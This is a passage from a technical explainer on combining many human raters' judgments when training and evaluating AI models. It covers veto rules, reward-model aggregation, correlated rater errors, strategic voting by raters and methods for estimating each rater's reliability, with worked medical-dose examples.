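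Blocking power also depends on which outputs are in the pool. Suppose someone has written a prompt to draw out harmful answers, and eight of the ten candidates are dangerous. If only raters 4 and 5 object, and they rank the answers alike, they can block just the worst three. A proportional veto is a reasonable way to share power between groups with different values, but it gives too little protection when most of the outputs are harmful.

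When there are more outputs than raters, any rater who rejects her last choice can block it by herself. A developer who generates many outputs for a small panel therefore gives every rater at least one veto.

### The approval-weighted veto core

One way to exclude outputs with little support is to double every group's blocking power. Any output that more than half the raters reject is then excluded, but a minority of 10% can exclude 20% of the outputs.

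Dong and colleagues prefer the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the objectors with the raters who accept the output. A group *S* whose members all reject an output can block it if

$$\frac{|S|}{\text{number of raters who accept it}} \;>\; 1-\text{share of outputs that every member prefers to it}.$$

An output that nobody accepts fails automatically.

Suppose that the medicine example has a fourth answer, D, which gives the right dose but says to repeat it too soon. Raters 4 and 5 reject it, though they think it less bad than A. The other three accept it, and Rater 1 still ranks the refusal last. A group can block an answer if the fraction for the rule is larger than the fraction in the third column:

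| Answer | Objectors | Share of answers they don't all prefer to it | Objectors ÷ all raters (disapproval veto core) | Objectors ÷ accepting raters (approval-weighted veto core) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dangerous dose) | 4 and 5 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| B (short, correct) | None | – | – | – |
| C (refusal) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| D (repeated too soon) | 4 and 5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/3 |

Both rules exclude A and keep B and C, though under the approval-weighted rule Rater 1 fails to block C only because 1/4 is not larger than 1/4. The disapproval veto core keeps D because two objectors out of five are too few to block it, but the approval-weighted rule excludes D because two objectors are enough against three supporters.

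An output fails the approval-weighted rule if more than half the raters reject it, even if those raters don't agree on a better output. The objectors then outnumber the supporters, so the left-hand side is above 1, and the right-hand side is never more than 1.

The veto power of a group of *s* raters, up to half of the total, is *s*/(*n* − *s*). The hardest case for the group is when everyone else accepts the output, which makes *n* − *s* supporters. Small groups therefore gain little over the proportional rule, while groups close to half gain a great deal:

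| Group's share of the raters | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Doubled power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Oddly, the doubled rule can also make an output acceptable when another person joins the panel and rejects it. The newcomer makes the existing group of objectors a smaller fraction of all raters, and may not share enough of the group's preferences to join it. The approval-weighted rule avoids this because a new objector leaves the number of supporters unchanged, so the existing group can still block the output.

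Applying the approval-weighted core first, then the disapproval Smith set to what remains, meets all three of the paper's requirements. The analysis assumes that raters vote honestly, but a group that wanted more influence could reject outputs it can tolerate and rank them last. The paper leaves open how well its rules resist this.

### Two rules based on welfare

Dong and colleagues compare these rules with two others that use the sizes of the raters' scores. Both rely on each rater's cut-off, the lowest score at which she accepts an output.

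*Approval relative utilitarianism* accepts an output if its average score is at least the average cut-off. The other baseline *minimises the margin of disapproval*. It adds up how far the output falls below the cut-off of each rater who rejects it,

$$\sum_i \max\{0,\;\tau_i-u_i(y)\},$$

where τ is a rater's cut-off and *u* her score, and keeps only the outputs with the smallest total.

In the medicine example with its original three answers, suppose the cut-off is 0.2 for raters 2 and 3 and 0.3 for the others, an average of 0.26. Approval relative utilitarianism accepts every answer, including the dangerous one with its average of 0.64, so it has the same weakness as a plain average. The total shortfalls are 0.3 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, so the other baseline accepts only B. But if every answer were dangerous, that baseline would still accept the one with the smallest shortfall.

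### How often the rules disagree about chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues took their evidence about AI outputs from OpenAI's CoVal data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each person up to 20 prompts on which people's values differ. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and could also flag answers as unacceptable, which makes the data unusually close to what a lexicographic rule needs.

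The prompts are synthetic, and many are about contested subjects such as universal basic income. A language model generated different points of view on the ideal response, then wrote answers to match them. Hitzig and colleagues say that the data doesn't perfectly represent what all people want from AI, and that other prompts or participants would give different results.

One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Of 14 participants, nine flagged an answer saying that people should definitely stop, and four flagged one that defended beef as part of people's heritage. One participant flagged all four answers and explained that "we all deserve good things". If every rater had a veto, that person alone would have ruled out every answer. The majority threshold and both veto cores exclude only the answer that tells people to stop.

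Some participants flagged an answer but ranked it above one they accepted. One person, judging answers about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, flagged two answers for giving a particular perspective, then ranked one of them first. This may have been a slip, or the person may have thought that the answer was good but that a chatbot shouldn't take sides.

The paper's rules assume that raters never score an accepted answer below their own cut-off, so Dong and colleagues raised any such answer to the cut-off. In effect, this lets the flag override the ranking. That is sensible if the flag is what the rater meant, but it also removes some of the difference between quality and permission that separate votes are supposed to record.

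They converted the rankings into scores and left out prompts on which nobody flagged an answer. This left 319 prompts, 175 of which had at least one answer that every participant accepted. The next table counts the prompts on which each rule accepted at least one answer of the kind described:

| Rule | A minority could block it under the disapproval veto core | Fewer than half accepted it | Not everyone accepted it, though a unanimous answer existed (of 175) |
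|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 | 154 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval relative utilitarianism | 12 | 9 | 132 |
| Smallest total shortfall | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Many of the zeros follow from the definitions, so the informative figures are those for rules without a guarantee. The differences between the rules matter in practice, since the majority threshold and the disapproval veto core each failed the other's test on about 16% of prompts.

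The 50 failures of the majority threshold involve fairly large minorities. With four answers, a group of at most half the raters can block an answer only if it contains more than a quarter of them and all its members rank that answer last. A united group of 10% couldn't have blocked anything, so the test doesn't measure how often the majority threshold overrode smaller minorities.

We also can't tell from the figures which verdicts were right. Most of these answers express opinions, and an answer that a minority can block isn't necessarily harmful. The shares would be lower if the count included prompts on which nobody objected. The experiments don't include training a model on the verdicts.

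With more options, the disapproval veto core can fail more badly. Dong and colleagues built 60 test cases about who should receive a kidney, each with 301 voters and 100 possible recipients. In a typical case, the least popular recipient that the core accepted had the approval of only 8% of voters. In 37 of the 60 cases, the majority threshold accepted someone whom a minority could block. The approval-weighted core avoided both problems in every case, as its theorems guarantee. It therefore looks like the best general-purpose rule of these when raters have authority and disagree about values, though a pharmacist's veto is still safer for catching a lethal dose.

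### When stakeholders judge a model as a whole

Hospitals and regulators may care more about how often a model fails than about any single answer. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider a developer who has several versions of a model and can send each conversation to one of them at random. Each stakeholder accepts or rejects a mixture of versions according to its average performance.

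In their example, a strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts but refuses 12% of harmless requests. For a lenient version, the rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital allows at most 9% needless refusals, so neither version satisfies both. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one, the combined rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%, which both accept.

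Now suppose a regulator allows at most 0.3% of replies to be harmful. At least 87.5% of conversations must then go to the strict version, but the hospital accepts no more than 70%. No mixture satisfies everyone, so Teh and Goldberg look for a mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject.

The smallest possible number of rejections here is one. If 65% of conversations go to the strict version, only the regulator rejects the mixture, and if 90% do, only the hospital rejects it, so counting rejections can't decide between the two. If the regulator's limit is law, the developer should treat it as a fixed requirement and minimise rejections among the other stakeholders. The count also doesn't measure how badly the mixture fails each stakeholder. Teh and Goldberg accept this because the total shortfall can be small even when the mixture narrowly misses many stakeholders' limits.

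A mixture works for limits on average rates, but it doesn't make a dangerous answer acceptable to the person who receives it. The method can therefore help a developer choose which versions to deploy, but it can't replace verdicts on individual outputs.

Finding the best mixture can take a lot of computing. With two versions it is easy, because each stakeholder accepts a range of proportions and the developer only has to find the point that lies in the most ranges. For any fixed number of versions, an exact method takes time that grows as a power of the number of stakeholders. That power is roughly three for three versions and rises with each additional version. When the number of versions isn't fixed, Teh and Goldberg prove that no efficient method can always get as close as we like to the smallest number of rejections, unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. This is true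 even if the developer knows every stakeholder's requirements exactly.

She may not know them, since a customer may keep its test data private. She can still propose a mixture and ask whether the stakeholder accepts it. After enough questions, she can work out which mixtures that stakeholder accepts, but each answer may require a new evaluation.

With thousands of stakeholders, she can ask only some of them. A random sample is enough to estimate how many would reject each mixture, and the sample size needed for a given margin of error doesn't depend on the total number of stakeholders. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, the mixture that was best for a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than 10 rejections above the minimum possible. The theorem's limit on the error is too loose to be useful at that sample size, so the encouraging result depends on how the simulated stakeholders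 were generated.

A developer who always consults the same internal teams or large customers has no such guarantee. Suppose everyone she consults accepts any mixture of versions 1 and 2 and rejects any mixture that includes version 3. She chooses an equal mix of versions 1 and 2. The people she didn't ask might accept only version 1. They would then all reject her choice, even though version 1 alone would have satisfied everyone. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more versions, no fixed procedure for choosing whom to ask can rule this out, however many questions she asks the people she consults.

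Random selection still won't protect every small group. If ten of 10,000 stakeholders share an unusual requirement, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 90% of the time. A developer who already knows that such a group faces a particular danger should consult the group directly.

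## When does adding more raters make the result worse?

Adding raters makes a collective verdict worse if the developer sets the wrong threshold for excluding an output. As a panel grows, the share of raters who reject an output approaches the probability that a single rater would reject it. Suppose that raters reject 2% of good outputs by mistake and 40% of bad ones. A large panel can then tell good from bad almost perfectly if the share of rejections needed to exclude an output is between 2% and 40%. With a threshold below 2%, the panel excludes nearly every good output, and with one above 40%, it accepts nearly every bad one.

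This reasoning assumes that raters make mistakes independently and vote honestly. When they don't, a larger panel can make the result worse even with a sensible threshold.

### False alarms add up

Suppose that a single rejection excludes an output, and each rater independently rejects 2% of good outputs by mistake. The chance that at least one of *n* raters rejects a good output is

$$1-0.98^{\,n},$$

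which is 10% for five raters, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200.

The obvious remedy is to require more than one rejection, but some harms are hard to see, and the developer then misses more of those. With 50 raters, the trade-off looks like this:

| Rejections needed | Good outputs excluded | Harmful outputs excluded, if each rater spots the harm 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 97% |
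| 3 | 8% | 89% |
| 4 | 2% | 75% |

A larger panel eases the trade-off if the developer sets the threshold as a share of the raters. With 500 raters and a threshold of 5%, both kinds of error fall below one in 10,000.

A per-rater break has no threshold, but mistaken rejections still matter if *M* is larger than the number of raters, which it must be to guarantee a correct order. One rejection then outweighs any difference in welfare. Two equally good outputs receive different numbers of mistaken rejections 69% of the time with 50 raters and 94% of the time with 1,000, so the order of the good outputs is mostly luck. If the developer instead keeps *M* at 10, chance differences in rejections typically separate the two scores by 0.28 points with 50 raters and 0.06 with 1,000. Adding raters then helps, but a few objectors can no longer keep an output at the bottom.

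### When most raters miss the harm

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for large panels. If each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a majority of *n* voters is right (for odd *n*) is

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When *p* is above one half, this rises towards 1 as *n* grows. When *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

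| Raters | Majority spots the harm, *p* = 0.6 | Majority spots the harm, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If a harm is subtle enough that most raters miss it, a developer who relies on majority votes is more likely to catch it with one rater than with a hundred. Lowering the share of rejections needed to exclude an output solves this. If five rejections from 25 raters are enough, the panel excludes 99% of the harms that each rater spots with probability 0.4. If each rater wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, the panel wrongly excludes only about one in 8,000.

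The theorem also fails when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater spots 75% of ordinary harms but only 15% of a harder kind that makes up a quarter of the total. Each rater then spots 60% of all harms, and applying the theorem to that average would predict that a majority vote of 101 raters catches 98%. In fact the vote catches nearly all the ordinary harms and none of the hard ones, or 75% overall, and a larger panel does no better. For the hard kind, adding raters makes the result worse, because a single rater would have caught 15%.

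Statisticians express this as an effective number of raters. If any two raters' votes have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* votes is only as steady as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example ρ is about 0.28, so 101 raters are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this in panels of language models that judge other models' outputs. Nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and the best single judge did better than the whole panel because majority voting combined its judgments with weaker, redundant ones. By the formula above, two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.3 effective votes.

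Human raters also share mistakes. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of toxicity ratings, compared raters who belong to the group a text is about (insiders) with raters who don't (outsiders). Outsiders sometimes missed harm that insiders recognised or saw harm in content that insiders considered benign. They rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A panel made up mostly of outsiders would therefore share both kinds of mistake, and adding more outsiders would make the majority repeat them more consistently.

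A more varied panel should help, but it isn't obvious which differences matter. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters who had seen more toxic content online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict the ratings by themselves. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, yet the raters' demographics explained little of the disagreement. Balancing a panel by age and ethnicity may therefore fail to remove many shared errors.

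### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both truthful and harmless, and three raters judge it as follows:

| | Truthful? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each rater's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. A developer who takes a separate vote on each quality accepts the answer, while one who takes a single vote on the whole answer subtracts the large penalty for unacceptability.

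A single rater who applies the definition correctly can't contradict herself in this way, but a panel can, and large panels can do so more often than small ones. If each rater has a 65% chance of finding the answer truthful and, independently, a 65% chance of finding it harmless, she has about a 42% chance of accepting it. Three such raters produce contradictory majorities 13% of the time, and 101 produce them 94% of the time.

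A stricter limit on each separate vote prevents an answer from passing when most raters reject it. If more than half the raters reject an answer, each for at least one of two reasons, then more than a quarter must share a reason. So the developer can exclude any answer that more than a quarter of raters find untruthful, or more than a quarter find harmful. With *k* qualities, the limit is 1/(2*k*). The stricter limit also excludes some answers that most raters accept, such as one that 30% consider untruthful and nobody considers harmful.

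Sometimes the developer has to hold a separate vote on each quality, such as when a pharmacist judges the dose and other people judge the tone. Nobody then gives an overall verdict, so the contradiction can't appear in the data, even if most people would have rejected the answer.

### What pooled comparisons hide

Ordinary reward-model training pools all raters' comparisons, without a vote on which outputs are acceptable. As a result, it ranks outputs by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers an output *y* to a random alternative *z*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this result for human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

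The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. Where the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, its slope with respect to every score is zero, which means that

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side increases with *r*(*y*), so the output with the higher score also has the higher Borda count. Adding raters makes the estimate of the Borda count more precise, but the developer may want to rank outputs by something else.

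In the medicine example, Raters 1, 2 and 3 rank the dangerous dose A first, the correct answer B second and the refusal C last. Raters 4 and 5 rank B first, C second and A last. If we count each rater's preference for one answer over another as a win, B has seven wins, A has six and C has two. So B ranks first when we pool the comparisons, although A ranked first on the plain average of the welfare scores.

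In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of votes, with colours for answers, to criticise this kind of training because the majority's favourite loses. They recommend a *maximal lottery*, which picks an output at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority contests. If one output beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects that output, so in the medicine example it would give the dangerous dose every time.

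However, the Borda count protects the parent only because of which answers happen to be compared. If the developer leaves C out, A beats B by three votes to two. If she keeps C but adds a near-copy of A that every rater ranks just below the original, A has 11 wins and B has nine. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often generate many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies may depend more on sampling than on anyone's preferences. They describe a version of the training loss that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer must first decide what counts as similar.

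Asking more raters about each comparison can make the result worse. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each comparison and train only on the majority's choice. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. A, the dangerous dose, beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it comes first. A developer who asks all five raters about every pair and keeps the majority's choice therefore gets A, while one who trains on single votes from random raters gets the correct answer.

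A per-rater break doesn't solve this if the developer converts the scores into comparisons before training. Raters 4 and 5 already rank A last, and a comparison records only which answer is better, so subtracting a million points from their scores for A changes nothing. Relabelling the comparisons by the collective verdict does solve it. If 80% must accept and A fails, the developer can count B and C as the winners of every comparison with A. B then has ten wins, C has five and A has none. Unacceptable outputs also stop affecting the order of acceptable ones, since every acceptable output gets the same number of wins over them.

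Among acceptable outputs, pooled comparisons still don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for poorer students. Suppose that 80% of users rate advice without the grant at 0.6 and advice with it at 0.5, while the other 20% rate them at 0.1 and 0.9. Advice without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, but advice with it has the higher mean score, 0.58 against 0.50. A break can't help because both answers are acceptable. Training on the welfare scores themselves can help, because a model fitted by least squares, which minimises squared errors, learns the mean.

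### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one output to another, the Borda count respects that preference, but a trained reward model may not. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) represents each output as a list of numerical features and the reward as a weighted sum of them, using the same weights for every output. This matches a common design in which the developer trains only the last layer of a reward model.

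The theorem covers every loss function that is strictly convex, or that is convex and never falls as the losing output's score rises relative to the winner's. The only other requirement is that some gap in scores gives a lower loss than a tie. For every such loss, including Bradley–Terry, there is a set of outputs and raters for which the trained reward reverses a preference that all the raters share, even when every rater provides a complete ranking.

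*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with a simpler case, in which one rater compares three outputs and training has to keep the weights small. Suppose the two features are detail and safety, with output *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 0) and *c* at (−0.1, 0.1). A rater who gives detail a weight of 0.5 and safety a weight of 1 values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers *c* to *b*. If the squares of the trained weights must add up to 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest near weights of 0.998 and 0.056. These give *c* a score of about −0.09, below *b*'s score of 0. Both comparisons with *a* involve large differences, mainly in detail, so training puts nearly all of the limited weight on detail.

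With a single rater, training can enlarge the weights until every pair is in the right order. Disagreement between raters limits how large the weights can grow, because if some prefer *a* to *b* and others prefer *b* to *a*, any large gap between the scores of *a* and *b* increases the training loss. Adding raters who disagree about some outputs can therefore make training reverse a preference they all share about others.

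*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) nevertheless lists Bradley–Terry training as respecting unanimous preferences. That is correct if each output can have any score, but not if scores are weighted sums, as in the theorem. More flexible formulas can also fail. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only three raters, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights.

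Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Two or three principles can easily rank two answers the same way, whereas a large group of people rarely agrees perfectly. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward. They show that, under some further assumptions, weighted sums respect unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions and involve differences of equal size. This suggests choosing training pairs more carefully, although real datasets won't meet those conditions exactly.

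Ge and colleagues instead change the rule to consider only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule fills the ranking from the top. From the outputs that can go in each place, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. They present this as theory and don't claim that it outperforms existing training.

A collective break fixes part of the problem. For outputs that raters have already judged, the developer can apply their verdicts directly, and no reward model can reverse them. For new outputs, she needs a model to predict the verdict, and the prediction may be wrong even where every rater would agree. The break also doesn't help when two outputs are both acceptable and everyone prefers the same one.

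### Rejecting every rival

A large break tempts raters to reject outputs they can tolerate. Suppose five raters find all three of these outputs acceptable:

| Output | Rater 1 | Each of Raters 2 to 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

If everyone votes honestly, Y wins. Rater 1 can't change this by exaggerating her scores, because even if she gives X full marks and the others zero, Y still leads X by 0.64 to 0.52. But with a per-rater break of 6, which is large enough to guarantee the order with five raters, she can make X win by rejecting Y and Z. Their means fall to −0.42 and −0.68, while X's is 0.50. Any break above 1.4 lets her do this.

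Other raters may respond by rejecting everything except their own favourites. The output ranked first by the most raters then has the fewest rejections, and the rule becomes an ordinary plurality vote. In the medicine example, the dangerous dose would have two rejections, the correct answer three and the refusal five, so the dangerous dose would win no matter how large the break was.

If one rejection is enough to exclude an output, adding raters increases the risk of manipulation, just as it increases false alarms. Suppose that 1% of raters would reject an acceptable output to help a rival. A panel of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one such rater. Requiring 80% to accept would stop Rater 1 from excluding Y by herself, but she and one ally could still exclude it.

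Raters can manipulate the result even without a break. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the medicine example, if two of the three raters who like A falsely rank B last, A, the dangerous dose, comes first with six wins, ahead of B with five and C with four.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what is lost by making a method *strategyproof*, meaning that no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can reduce average welfare almost to zero in the worst case by exaggerating her preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

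They also prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, or 20% for five raters and 2% for 50. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two outputs. Either kind of rule can choose an output that is terrible for most raters. The worst case may be rare, but the guarantee weakens with each added rater.

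Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by accepting a small temptation to lie. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median rater's value for each one, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. One rater can't move a median far by exaggerating. If there are *d* features and each of *k* raters makes *n* comparisons, the loss of average welfare is at most about

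$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}\;+\;\kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The factor κ measures how well the comparisons cover the outputs that the best policy would produce. More raters shrink the left-hand term and enlarge the right-hand one. To keep the right-hand term constant, a developer who doubles the panel needs four times as many comparisons from each rater.

The result assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Banning unacceptable outputs could violate the second assumption. For example, if the most detailed answers are also the most dangerous, the policy can't adjust detail and safety independently. The method also maximises average welfare without acceptability votes, so it doesn't show how much worse the outcome would be if a lexicographic rule had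 to keep raters honest.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can reduce the influence of careless raters by estimating how often each one errs. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without knowing the right answers, and Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, build on it:

1. The developer starts with the majority's verdict on each output.
2. She estimates how often each rater gives each possible label when the true label is good, and when it is bad.
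3. She uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Separate error rates for good and bad outputs account for strict and lenient raters. If a strict rater rejects 90% of bad outputs and 30% of good ones, her rejection multiplies the odds that an output is bad by only 3, but her acceptance divides them by 7.

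Dawid and Skene's method then picks the most probable label, while *STABLEVAL* keeps the probabilities and averages them to score whole AI systems. In simulations where up to 40% of raters were hostile, majority voting's errors grew sharply, and Dawid and Skene's method came closest to the true labels. Even so, every method ranked the systems in nearly the right order. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which raters agreed unanimously only 16.6% of the time, *STABLEVAL* gave the most stable rankings when the researchers removed some raters at random. On two datasets with more agreement, all the methods were perfectly stable, and on a small medical dataset majority voting was slightly more stable.

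Bonagiri and colleagues assume that raters err independently given the true label. When raters share a blind spot, that assumption fails and the method can make the result worse. If a pharmacist is the only one of 50 raters who recognises lethal doses, her rejections look like false alarms, and the calculation reduces her influence. To prevent this, developers can include some outputs whose correct verdicts they already know and measure raters' reliability on those.

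### Keeping disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or are using different standards. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The data didn't label which was which, but the model still detected the conflict. When they ranked responses by a cautious estimate from the low end of the range, the model favoured responses that answered jailbreak prompts much less often.

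In the medicine example, a developer could rank answers by their second-lowest score. B would score 0.6, and A and C would each score 0.2. Like a small break, this rule lowers the rank of outputs that some raters strongly dislike. But it also lowers that of a harmless joke that half the raters love and half find dull, and it ignores an objection from only one rater.

Recording who gave each judgment also helps. If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, the developer can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of views if preferences have a fairly simple structure.

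Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) and *Just a strange pic* (2025) both asked raters how harmful generated images were to themselves and to others. In *Just a strange pic*, raters gave lower scores for harm to themselves than for harm to others, and the gap differed between men and women and between White and non-White raters. An acceptability vote should therefore state whose harm counts. Otherwise, some raters may reject an output on other people's behalf while others consider only themselves.

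### Sending split cases to experts

A developer can also use a large panel to decide which outputs an expert should examine. Suppose 25 raters judge each output, and any output with at least two rejections goes to an expert. If each rater wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, the expert sees 9% of the good outputs. She also sees 91% of the harmful outputs that each rater has a 15% chance of spotting, while a majority vote would exclude almost none of them. If she judges 95% of the outputs she examines correctly, the procedure excludes 86% of those harmful outputs and fewer than 0.5% of the good ones.

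These figures assume independent raters and don't cover dangers that no rater notices. To catch some of these, a developer could also send the expert a random sample of the outputs that every rater accepted. A rule that protects minorities, rather than an expert, should settle split votes about values.
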